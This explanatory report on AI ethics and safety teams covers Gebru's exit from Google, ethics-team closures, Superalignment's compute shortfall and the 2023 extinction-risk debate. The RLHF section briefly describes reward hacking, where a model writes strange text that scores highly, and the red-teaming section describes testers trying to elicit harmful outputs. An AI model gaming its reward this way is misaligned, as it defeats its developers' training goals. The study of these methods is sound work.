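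"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argued that the people most likely to be harmed by climate change were the least likely to benefit from large language models. Rising seas threaten the Maldives, for example, but nobody was building large models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

The next concern was the training data. Text from the web over-represents young people and rich countries, and it contains a lot of abuse. It can also preserve attitudes that are becoming outdated. For example, the #MeToo movement changed what many people consider acceptable behaviour towards women, but a model trained on older text would reflect the earlier norms. Bender and colleagues recommended that teams budget for documentation and collect only as much text as they could document within that budget.

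They also thought the race to build larger models wasted research effort that could have gone to other methods, or to languages with less text available. Large models were scoring well on tests of language understanding, but researchers who carefully altered the tests found that some of those scores came from accidental clues in the questions.

The title comes from the last part of the argument. People automatically look for a speaker's meaning behind fluent text, but Bender and colleagues argued that a language model has no meaning to convey, because it joins sequences of words according to how often they occur together. They called it a "stochastic parrot", where "stochastic" means governed by probability. They cited the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his Arabic post, "good morning", into Hebrew as "attack them". They also warned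 that extremists could use GPT-3 to fill message boards with imaginary supporters, and that attackers could extract personal information from a model's training data.

The claim about meaning has aged worst, for much the same reason as the comparison with a Magic 8 Ball. Most of the rest doesn't depend on it. A model that understood everything it wrote could still leak someone's address or help an extremist recruit. Those two warnings are also close to AI safety researchers' concerns about misuse.

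Much of the paper, which had 128 references, summarised earlier research. But it was awkward for Google because an employee was publicly asking whether the company should be building large language models at all. Google's researchers had invented the Transformer, the design behind BERT and GPT-3, and BERT helped run the company's search engine, its main source of income.

### How did Gebru leave Google?

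Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces an email from Gebru to colleagues and the reply that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, sent to staff. Gebru and Dean agree on the outline of the dispute but describe it very differently.

By Gebru's account, she told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before anyone had written it, and the draft went to more than 30 researchers for comment. In November she got about two and a half hours' notice of a meeting, where her manager's manager told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Nobody would tell her who had objected. Her manager eventually offered to read her the feedback from a confidential document. She wrote a detailed response, and Google again told her to retract.

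Dean said the authors had broken Google's rule requiring two weeks to review a paper. They had shared this one a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers from several departments then decided that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". In his view, it discussed the environmental impact and bias of large models but ignored later gains in efficiency and new ways to reduce bias.

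Both accounts of the timing could be true, since Gebru could have warned the policy staff months ahead and still requested the formal review too late. Dean's scientific objection is weaker. MIT Technology Review obtained the draft and found that it did mention work on smaller models and on measuring bias but argued that this work had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of their literature reviews.

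FAccT accepted the paper nine days after Gebru's departure, according to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*. So academic reviewers thought it was good enough to publish, but they were not judging whether it would embarrass Google.

Before she left, Gebru sent two emails about the dispute. In one, to an internal group called Google Brain Women and Allies, she complained that only about 14 percent of her organisation's new staff that year were women. She told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing would change, and advised them to look for ways to put pressure on the company from outside.

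Gebru's other email, to her managers, has not been published. By her account, reported by DatacenterDynamics, she refused to retract the paper without further discussion and said she would otherwise resign after a suitable period. According to Dean, she also demanded the exact feedback and the name of everyone the managers had consulted. Google rejected the conditions, treated the email as an immediate resignation, and cut off her access to company systems. On 2 December she announced on Twitter that Google had forced her out.

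Google says Gebru resigned, and she says the company fired her. She had offered to leave on a date to be agreed, but Google ended her employment immediately. It also reportedly complained that her email to the women's group was "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", which it would not have needed to say if it were only accepting a resignation. Both sides agree that her departure followed Google's request to withdraw the paper (Fortune, 2020).

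More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people soon signed a protest letter. Fortune reported that, at about the same time, the US National Labor Relations Board accused Google of using "terminations and intimidation in order to quell workplace activism". The accusation fits Gebru's complaint about the company, but it concerned a separate case.

The published paper shows how the dispute affected Gebru's co-authors. In a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2021) named seven people who had worked on the paper, and by Dean's count five of them were Google employees. Only four names appear on it, and three of the five Google researchers are missing. Gebru is listed under Black in AI, an organisation she co-founded, and the fourth author is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", an obvious pseudonym for Margaret Mitchell.

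### Mitchell's dismissal and Google's changes

Google dismissed Mitchell on 19 February 2021. According to press reports, she had used software to search her messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru, and Google had locked her account in January. Google said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Many employers would punish that, so her dismissal isn't clear evidence that Google was suppressing ethics research. But she would have had little reason to search her messages if Google had handled Gebru's case differently.

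That same week, Google put Marian Croak, a vice-president of engineering, in charge of a new central organisation for responsible AI. According to NDTV, it also finished an internal investigation into Gebru's departure, and Dean promised to clarify how researchers could get approval to publish. In December he had blamed Gebru and her co-authors for not following the approval process, but by February he accepted that the process needed work.

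Google kept its Ethical AI team but replaced its leaders and retained control over publication. Gebru later founded DAIR. Emily Bender, a tenured professor at the University of Washington, could defend the paper publicly without risking her job. She feared that the affair would discourage other ethics researchers, many of whom worked for large technology companies because those companies had the money.

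### Closures at Meta, Twitter and Microsoft

Emails document Gebru's case at Google. Much less is known about the decisions at Microsoft, Meta and Twitter, and most of it comes from press reports and short corporate statements.

| Date | Team | Reported size | Company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Meta, Responsible Innovation | About two dozen | Most members would do similar work elsewhere in the company |
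| November 2022 | Twitter, Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability (META) | Small; all but one reportedly lost their jobs | Twitter needed to cut costs across the company |
| March 2023 | Microsoft, Ethics and Society | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | The Office of Responsible AI remained |
| November 2023 | Meta, Responsible AI | Not reported | Most members would move to generative AI, and the company would keep investing in responsible AI |

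Twitter's ethics team had tested the company's own software and published the results, including evidence of bias in how it cropped photographs. Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and within days dismissed about half of its staff, including the ethics team. The team's head, Rumman Chowdhury, had earlier co-written a study of why such teams struggle.

Microsoft's reply was accurate but left out the difference between the two teams. The Office of Responsible AI wrote the company's rules, while Ethics and Society helped designers and engineers apply them to products. Microsoft moved most of the Ethics and Society team elsewhere in October 2022. In a leaked recording of a meeting that month, an executive reportedly said that senior leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly. Microsoft later dismissed the remaining seven members during a round of 10,000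 job cuts. Their salaries made almost no difference to a company of that size, so saving money can't be the whole explanation.

Meta mainly transferred staff in both of its closures, which makes them harder to judge. Moving an ethics specialist into a product team could help, because she would see a design before it was finished. But she would report to the people whose launch she might need to delay. It is impossible to say how much ethics work Meta lost without knowing what the transferred staff did next.

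### What did ethics staff say about their jobs?

Three interview studies describe these teams before most of the closures. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) is based on direct observation of the industry and interviews with 17 people who were responsible for ethics in their companies or had made it a personal mission. Each company had more than 1,000 employees and a substantial presence in California.

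For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people working on responsible AI projects and discussed the early results at a workshop. Chowdhury co-wrote the study while she worked at the consulting firm Accenture.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars. Most participants were current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and four worked in machine learning without specialising in ethics. One of the researchers worked for Google.

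Product teams usually told ethics staff that their work mattered and that they were happy to help, but problems arose when a recommendation threatened a launch date. Ali and colleagues found that product managers controlled the time and money, and often consulted the ethics team only after training the model. By then, correcting the data could mean missing the deadline. A former ethics worker said that sometimes no vice-president would support her team if it got in the way of a launch.

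So ethics staff relied on tact. One almost never said "fairness" or "ethics" to engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product. Another tried to find out who had the most influence on each team before presenting his results. This worked with sympathetic colleagues, but it meant whether a company fixed a problem could depend on who happened to be involved.

Performance targets caused another problem. Employees earned promotion by increasing revenue or the number of users, as Metcalf and colleagues also found, and fairness had no agreed measure. One intern had to show that a company would lose more money by leaving its product alone than by slowing the spread of content, but he never saw evidence strong enough to prove it. When ethics staff offered engineers tools that compared a model's performance across groups, the engineers asked what score was good enough, 80 or 85 percent,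 and often there was no answer.

Frequent reorganisations then broke up the relationships that ethics staff depended on. The same intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues also asked ten product managers they knew at large technology companies about their employers' ethics teams. Only one of the six who replied had heard of such a team, though the sample is tiny.

If a company has no formal procedure for stopping a harmful product, an individual employee has to object. Dave, whose name Ali and colleagues changed, had started AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to discover a serious problem just before a launch and have no protection if he reported it. Women and people of colour often felt more pressure, partly because they had experienced discrimination and found it harder to stay silent. Many participants mentioned Gebru as proof of the danger,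 which suggests Bender was right to fear a discouraging effect.

These interviews can't show how common such experiences were. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, though the people with the worst experiences may have signed agreements not to discuss them. A few participants described a better process, with a compulsory assessment at the start of a project and a committee that had to approve sensitive uses.

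The studies help explain the later closures. An employee told Metcalf and colleagues that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Rakova and colleagues found that companies commonly acted only in response to outside pressure. When executives fear a competitor more than a scandal, a team that exists to prevent scandals looks expensive to them. Microsoft's executives were probably in that position in early 2023, when ChatGPT was attracting millions of users and Google was hurrying to respond.

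Rakova and colleagues recommended giving people at several levels of a company the power to veto a product. The experts who criticised Google's council had asked for much the same thing.

### Who were the ethics teams' opponents?

Most of the resistance in these accounts came from company managers. At Google, it came from research executives and from reviewers whose names Gebru never learned. In the interview studies, it came mainly from product managers with deadlines and senior leaders who withheld support. Some engineers thought ethics was someone else's problem. One woman said a few reactions reminded her of abusive posts on Reddit.

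Metcalf and colleagues think the causes lie less with individual managers than with three beliefs common in the technology industry: that talent rises to the top, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market should decide what gets built. Someone who holds all three will welcome a better bias test but struggle to understand why a colleague would want to cancel the product.

Product deadlines are the best-supported explanation for why ethics staff had so little influence. Workers at different companies described the same pressure in interviews, and a Microsoft executive who had no obvious reason to invent it described it in a leaked recording. But deadlines alone explain the closures less well, because a manager who finds an ethics team inconvenient can ignore it without closing it.

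The strongest evidence for management control comes from Google, where executives ordered the withdrawal of a paper that questioned one of the company's main lines of research. Management control is a weaker explanation elsewhere, as there is no comparable record of executives at Twitter or Microsoft suppressing a particular piece of research before closing a team.

Twitter and Microsoft cut their ethics teams during wider layoffs, which explains the timing. Layoffs don't explain what happened at the other two companies, because Google was still growing in 2020 and Meta made its decision in September 2022, two months before its first mass layoffs. Even at Twitter and Microsoft, someone had to decide that the ethics team was dispensable.

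The evidence that AI safety teams displaced ethics teams is much weaker. Bristow and colleagues report one side's complaint that some companies punished people for raising present harms and later put money into AI safety's concerns, or at least paid lip service to them, but they don't test it. No account of these closures describes a company transferring an ethics team's budget or jobs to researchers working on loss of control, or a manager giving existential risk as the reason for a closure, either of which would be good evidence.

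The dates also count against the idea that concern about existential risk displaced the ethics teams. Gebru left Google more than two years before the public argument over extinction, and Meta closed its first team before the release of ChatGPT. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, was one of the best-known critics of the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, so work on existential risk is unlikely to have taken funding from ethics there.

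Musk cut Twitter's ethics team while laying off half the company, and its work did not pass to a safety team. Of the four companies, Twitter still gives the most reason to suspect that concern about AI safety displaced ethics work, because Musk had warned about dangerous AI for years and later signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause.

A less direct connection is more plausible. People worried about advanced AI helped to found OpenAI, whose models created the rush that left Microsoft's ethics team with so little support. If this is right, concern about AI safety harmed the ethics team by helping to produce a successful product, even though no safety team asked for the ethics team's budget.

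## How did safety teams fare at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and did they clash with ethics staff?

The rush to release products also hurt safety staff. In 2023 OpenAI put a co-founder in charge of its best-known safety team and publicly promised it computing power, but closed the team within a year. Safety researchers there fought mainly with managers and product staff, as ethics researchers did at other companies. There is little direct evidence that safety and ethics staff fought each other inside the labs, and they worked together on several projects.

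### How many people worked on safety?

Around 2023, an analyst roughly estimated that DeepMind and OpenAI each had 5 to 20 people working on safety, and that Anthropic had 10 to 40. He had made a fuller count in 2022, using staff web pages, conversations with employees, LinkedIn, and the names on research papers. For DeepMind, he counted everyone who had written a publication that the company labelled as safety. OpenAI didn't label its publications this way, so he decided which ones were about safety and counted the people who had written them.

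| Company | Employees on LinkedIn | 2022 count | Estimate around 2023 | Share of employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 1,722 | 20 | 5 to 20 | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| OpenAI | 1,268 | 20 | 5 to 20 | 0.4% to 1.6% |
| Anthropic | 164 | 15 | 10 to 40 | 6% to 24% |

Counting authors can overcount safety researchers by including an engineer who helped with one safety paper, or undercount them by missing someone who tests models all day and never publishes. The analyst also counted only work on existential risk, which excluded bias specialists. His range for OpenAI looks low, because one of its safety teams had about 25 members by May 2024, though that team may have grown after his count.

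Even so, these were small teams, about the size of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team before its cuts or Meta's Responsible Innovation team.

### GPT-2's staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and declined to publish the full version. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it was concerned that people would use the model to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples included fake news, impersonation and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

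OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters straight away, followed by 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, explain that the gaps allowed researchers to study each version before OpenAI released a larger one. Four outside institutions helped:

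- Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and the small final increase made OpenAI more willing to release the full model.
- The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. It trained versions on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias.
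- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could detect GPT-2's text.

OpenAI also watched online forums for signs of misuse and found people discussing it, but few who seemed able to carry it out. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of this discussion, so the warning may have drawn some attention to the danger. They could not rule out misuse by governments, which are harder to observe.

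The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an appeal to the company to publish GPT-2, described the flurry of coverage about AI research becoming too dangerous to release. Other people were already copying the model. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By November, withholding GPT-2 would no longer have stopped a determined group from getting a similar model.

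OpenAI found no strong evidence that GPT-2 was misused, but this doesn't show that delaying its release prevented misuse. The model may have been too unreliable to be much use to spammers. The delay did provide time for testing. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended that a neutral board choose who gets early access to a model. If the company chooses, auditors may fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. Gebru's dispute with Google had raised a similar concern.

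### The split that produced Anthropic

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and Jack Clark were among those who signed the GPT-2 announcement. They left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021.

An unofficial summary of Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, describes three "clans" before the split. Exploratory researchers wanted to make models more capable, and startup builders wanted products. The safety researchers, associated especially with the Amodeis, wanted to move cautiously and focus on misalignment and extreme risks.

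By this account, the clans fought over GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor. OpenAI planned to let customers use it through an interface the company controlled. Product leaders said this was the safest way to learn how the model behaved in real use and the quickest way to earn money. Safety researchers wanted more testing before any outsider used it. When staff discovered that GPT-3 could write code, the product side was thrilled, but the safety side saw it as a step towards systems that could speed up their own development.

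The deadlock ended in 2020 because OpenAI heard a rumour that Google might soon release a similar model, and so went ahead. Google in fact held back its own model for longer.

The safety researchers did not oppose building larger models. According to the summary, Dario Amodei concluded that larger language models might be the fastest route to AGI, and that OpenAI should get there first to gain time for safety work. Hao regards this as an excuse for racing. She also thinks Anthropic's founders wanted both more caution and control over advanced AI, and that their company later adopted much of OpenAI's scale and secrecy.

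Her criticism of the racing argument is strong, since any competitor could reason the same way, and then everyone would hurry. But if a rival would have built the model anyway, a more careful company in the lead might still reduce the danger. Whether Anthropic's founders were right therefore depends on how much their own work sped up their rivals.

### What happened to Superalignment?

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems far more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who had come from DeepMind. OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models.

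The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a share of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team would get 20 in total, or 5 a year if the company spread them evenly over four years. If OpenAI was using 400 units a year by the end of that period, the team's 5 units would be just over 1 percent of the compute used that year.

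The team did not get even this much, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work interviewed for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024). They said its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reviewed every quarter, and never came close to the promised level. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra processors between reviews. One source said nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20 percent, or whether most of it might arrive only in the fourth year. OODA Loop, a technology news site, published a similar account from a team member.

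Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, leaving the team without anyone powerful enough to argue for its share. On their account, the team suffered mainly because Sutskever lost the fight over Altman. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start, which would mean OpenAI was neglecting its promise even while Sutskever, one of its founders, ran the team.

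OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It later said it was upholding the commitment, which Altman described as covering safety work across the whole company. That description is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which made the commitment while introducing the new team. OpenAI could have settled the matter by publishing how much compute the team used.

Sutskever and Leike left within days of each other in May 2024, and OpenAI told the remaining members of their team, about 25 people, that it was reassigning them. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) reported that several other safety researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, had left by August.

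OpenAI moved the Superalignment team's work into its wider research division (Goldman, 2024). Holmes argued in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that this might help, but accepted that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, defended an approach based on rigorous testing and quick feedback. Safety researchers who work beside the people training a model can catch problems early. But they may learn little from current models about controlling a system far more intelligent than its testers, the problem Superalignment was set up to solve.

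### How did this compare with the ethics teams?

Superalignment started with advantages that few ethics teams had. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever led it, the company had publicly promised it resources, and in December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers working on the same problems. The team later struggled after Sutskever lost his influence, much as some ethics teams had struggled when their work threatened a launch and they had no senior supporter.

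OpenAI also required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing their shares in it. After Vox reported the terms, Altman said he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take back anyone's shares, and that the company would change it. Ethics staff at other companies had also refused interviews because of confidentiality agreements.

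Safety and ethics staff differed most in what they could do after they left. Gebru's DAIR started with $3.7 million in donations, while Anthropic had raised more than $7 billion from investors within about four years. Investors, unlike donors, expect a return. Safety researchers who knew how to train large models could sell them that skill, but an institute that criticises such models has little to offer them.

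Much less is known about disputes at DeepMind and Anthropic. DeepMind's safety team had no public break on this scale between 2018 and 2023. At Anthropic, the people most worried about safety ran the company, so they had no separate managers to oppose. This gave safety staff more power, but they also had to weigh caution against the need for revenue.

### Where did safety and ethics staff meet?

DeepMind created its Ethics & Society unit in October 2017. The unit's outside advisers included Nick Bostrom, and it planned to work with the AI Now Institute. At the time, a lab could seek advice from both communities without much controversy.

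In December 2021 a DeepMind team led by Laura Weidinger published a taxonomy of 21 risks from language models. It sorted them into six groups:

- discrimination, exclusion and toxic language
- information hazards, such as leaking private data
- misinformation
- malicious uses, such as fraud and cyberattacks
- harms from people trusting or confiding in a chatbot
- effects on jobs, unequal access and the environment

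Most of these concerns came from the AI ethics agenda, and *Stochastic Parrots* had raised several of them that March. None of the six headings covered loss of control. Yet the contributors included the safety researchers Geoffrey Irving and Zac Kenton, as well as Abeba Birhane, who is known for exposing racist and sexist material in training data. Safety researchers helped write a paper mostly about the ethics community's concerns, which is some evidence that they did not dismiss present harms.

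At OpenAI, policy research covered both safety and ethics. Solaiman and colleagues' report on GPT-2 discussed both extremist propaganda and bias. OpenAI tested the model for gender, racial and religious bias, though it acknowledged that the tests were not comprehensive. When the safety-minded staff who had held back GPT-2 released it, they published the results in a model card, a tool from AI ethics that briefly describes what a model is for and where it fails. Mitchell and Gebru had proposed the format with several colleagues while they worked at Google.

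Anthropic, a company founded out of fear of advanced AI, had a societal impacts team led by Deep Ganguli. The team tested models for bias and studied how they affected people, and some of its best-known work used methods from alignment research.

### Two methods that served both communities

The most important shared method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. It lets people train a model by comparing its answers, which is useful when nobody can write an exact rule for a good answer. The usual procedure has four steps:

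1. A language model writes two or more answers to the same request.
2. A person chooses the better one.
3. A second model, called the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of answers people choose.
4. The developers adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores.

If the reward model gives two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88 percent. In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty when the language model's writing drifts too far from how it wrote before. Otherwise the model may produce strange text that scores highly but that no person would like, which is called reward hacking.

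Safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback to give machines goals that are hard to specify. In an early experiment, they taught a simulated figure to do a backflip by asking people which of two attempts looked better. The method also offered ethics researchers a way to discourage slurs and abuse. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, produced about 25 percent fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but did not significantly improve on two tests of social biases, such as associating certain jobs with men.

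The summary of *Empire of AI* describes how a programmer reversed a sign in the training code, so the system rewarded what people disliked and the model became grotesquely offensive. Many employees saw this as a small sign of how little control they had. The incident would worry ethics researchers because of what the model wrote, and safety researchers because one wrong character had reversed its goal.

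Feedback training could make a product safer for its users but also harm the workers who trained it. Companies needed many people to compare answers and label bad ones. The summary describes a global network of contractors, and content moderators in Kenya whom OpenAI's suppliers paid very little to label disturbing material. Raji and Dobbe had criticised safety research for overlooking this kind of labour.

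It also made language models much easier to sell. Leike had worked on InstructGPT and ChatGPT, according to OODA Loop, so the commercial success that drew attention away from his safety team came partly from his own research. His complaint could still be right, but his involvement in both makes it hard to separate safety work from product work at OpenAI.

The other shared method was red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. A tester might ask for a racist joke, someone's home address or instructions for a weapon. In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic published 38,961 such attempts, most of them made by paid online workers. They found that larger models were harder to make misbehave if they had been trained with human feedback, while the other types they tested showed little change with size.

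Red teaming finds faults but is poor at measuring who suffers from them. If testers get a hiring model to insult women, they have found a problem, but they don't know whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men. To find out, they need an audit like *Gender Shades*, with the same test for each group. So red teaming probably suited the safety agenda better than the ethics one, because a single successful attack can show that a dangerous ability exists.

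### Did they clash with each other?

The most reliable accounts of conflict come from people who took part in it, and most of these accounts describe conflict between safety staff and managers. The table orders the main accounts by how close the source was to the events.

| Account | Source's position | Conflict described |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's posts, May 2024 | Led the team and had just resigned | Safety staff against product priorities |
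| Clark's remarks, 2022 | Co-founder of Anthropic, speaking about people he knew | Some long-term policy researchers ignored present problems |
| Kahn's report, 2024 | Journalist with about six anonymous sources close to the team | Superalignment against managers, over compute |
| *Empire of AI*, 2025 | Journalist's interviews and research, retold in an unofficial summary | Safety, exploratory and product staff, over releases |
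| Gebru's reaction to OpenAI's launch, in the same summary | Outsider to the company | An ethics researcher against OpenAI's founders |

Leike and Clark both had first-hand knowledge, but each had a reason to present events in a certain way. Leike was explaining why he resigned. Clark was criticising his own side, which makes his remark more believable, but he described attitudes and gave no example of a clash between two teams.

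Hao spoke to OpenAI's leaders, scientists and entry-level workers, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*. *The True Threat of OpenAI* (Deck, 2025) calls her history of the company meticulous. But executives barred her from the premises while she researched the book, according to the review blog Mal Warwick on Books, and people unhappy with OpenAI may have been more willing to talk to her. She also argues that the company focuses on speculative catastrophe rather than existing injustice, so she takes a position in the dispute between the communities. The summary adds another layer of interpretation, so its details deserve less confidence than the book's.

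The clearest clash between the two agendas in the summary involves Gebru, who never worked at OpenAI. When OpenAI launched in 2015, she saw a group of mostly white men receiving huge sums to protect humanity from hypothetical harms while AI was already harming marginalised people. Her response helped lead to the network that became Black in AI. This is good evidence that, well before 2018, an ethics researcher resented the money and standing given to OpenAI's founders, but it is little evidence of how colleagues inside a lab got along.

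None of these accounts describes safety staff blocking an ethics project, or ethics staff blocking a safety project, at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. Such conflicts may have gone unreported, because confidentiality agreements made people reluctant to talk and journalists had more reason to investigate the disputes over Altman and ChatGPT. The available evidence for tension between the two communities, and for conflict between safety staff and managers, is much stronger than the evidence for conflict between safety and ethics teams.

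### The teams in 2026

The most recent public count, from September 2025, only approximates the teams in 2026. It lists about 40 people working on technical safety research at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI, plus about 10 working on governance at Google DeepMind and another 10 at OpenAI. The analyst found organisations with an AI search tool and estimated staff numbers from their websites. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said his group had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 listed, so the lab figures could easily be wrong by as much.

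The safety teams at the three labs grew more slowly than the rest of the field, and their share of the technical safety researchers in the analyst's count fell from about a fifth in 2022 to about a seventh by 2025. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had about 50 of these researchers, more than any of the three labs.

OpenAI broke up another team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, one of the main contributors to the GPT-2 report, left the company. His group, AGI Readiness, had advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for more capable AI. Its members moved to other teams. Feedback training and red teaming are now part of ordinary product development, so many people who do this work may not be on a safety or ethics team.

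## Did warnings of extinction take public attention from present harms?

Warnings of extinction probably did not take much of the general public's attention from present harms. In three large experiments, headlines about AI wiping out humanity did not consistently make people less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. News stories also covered present harms far more often than extinction. Critics were at least as worried about the warnings' effect on editors, funders and lawmakers, but there is much less evidence about that.

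### What did the press cover before 2023?

Newspapers began writing much more about AI between 2014 and 2016. In one count covering 1991 to 2018, about 40 percent of mentions of AI came from the final year. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviews early research on this coverage and reports that most studies found it favourable overall. When journalists wrote about dangers, they wrote mainly about bias and discrimination, job losses, loss of control, and catastrophes such as war.

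Fear of runaway machines was in the news well before ChatGPT. *Mapping AI issues in media through NLP methods* found that critical articles about algorithms discussed bias, discrimination, surveillance and censorship, while those about robots and "AI" discussed autonomous machines. Both kinds of criticism were rare. In a related count of 29,342 British and American articles from 2015 to 2019, only about 7 percent were classed as critical.

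Bias and privacy probably received more coverage than extinction in these years, but the available counts don't prove it. *The news framing of artificial intelligence* examines 3,098 articles published by The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo over about a decade for four risks: surveillance, biased data, cyberattacks and false information. Nguyen (2023) arrived at much the same list in *How news media frame data risks in their coverage of big data*. Neither list includes extinction, so these studies can't show whether it received less coverage than bias and privacy.

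A few people had a large influence on this coverage. The journalist Cade Metz wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles. In a study of 30 years of British and American reporting, the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70 percent of the space given to AI scholars, and only 6 percent of the scholars were women. If a famous scientist changed his mind about the dangers of AI, the press was likely to report it at length.

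### The quarrel of spring 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter eight days later. The critics who replied included Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who had co-written "Stochastic Parrots". Bristow and colleagues write that some of the most deeply felt objections came from these critics, who had also been working to reduce AI's risks to society. On 29 March, Eliezer Yudkowsky went further than the letter and argued in Time that AI development should be shut down.

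Geoffrey Hinton announced on 1 May that he had left Google after a decade at the company. According to Fortune (2023), he resigned so that he could speak about the dangers of AI, after he suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people. CNN's Jennifer Korn reported that he wanted to "blow the whistle" on the technology he had helped develop. But he had not signed the pause letter, because he thought researchers in China would carry on if Americans stopped.

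An interviewer asked Hinton whether he wished he had given more support to earlier whistleblowers such as Timnit Gebru. He replied that their concerns were different from his and "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over. He added that it was easier to speak out after leaving a company.

Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, responded to Hinton's warnings in another Fortune (2023) article. She said discrimination, hateful language and non-consensual pornography were already hurting people, and that Hinton was "skipping over all of those things to worry about something farther off".

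When an interviewer asked Hinton about supporting a colleague who had lost her job after criticising large language models, he answered by ranking her concerns below his own. His remark is hard to dispute if taken literally, since a biased hiring model can't cause human extinction, but her former colleagues understandably took offence.

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement asking for the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, both signed it. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues pointed out in *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* that leading AI ethics researchers had signed neither the statement nor the pause letter.

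Over the following months, more critics complained that warnings of extinction were a distraction. In June, Meredith Whittaker said a ghost story was being used to "hijack attention" from the problem regulation needed to solve, and Deborah Raji said science fiction was distracting people from problems they could start working on. A *Nature* editorial that month argued that talk of doomsday served technology companies and hindered regulation of present harms. In October, Joy Buolamwini said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverted resources and legislators' attention.

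Some company executives agreed with them. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, said it was absurd to devote all the public's attention to a takeover by superintelligent machines. In November Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, warned that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems. These statements complicate the suspicion that the industry benefits from talk of extinction, because a company that expects such talk to lead to strict rules on its most powerful models has reason to call it a distraction.

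By July, journalists were asking about a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics. OODA Loop's *Talking about a 'schism' is ahistorical* (2023) argues that there was no schism because the two communities had never been united. The history supports this, since they grew from different books, conferences and donors. But the piece describes one side as inspired by "fantasies" and the other as addressing actual harms, which assumes the answer to the main question in dispute.

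### What did the press cover after ChatGPT?

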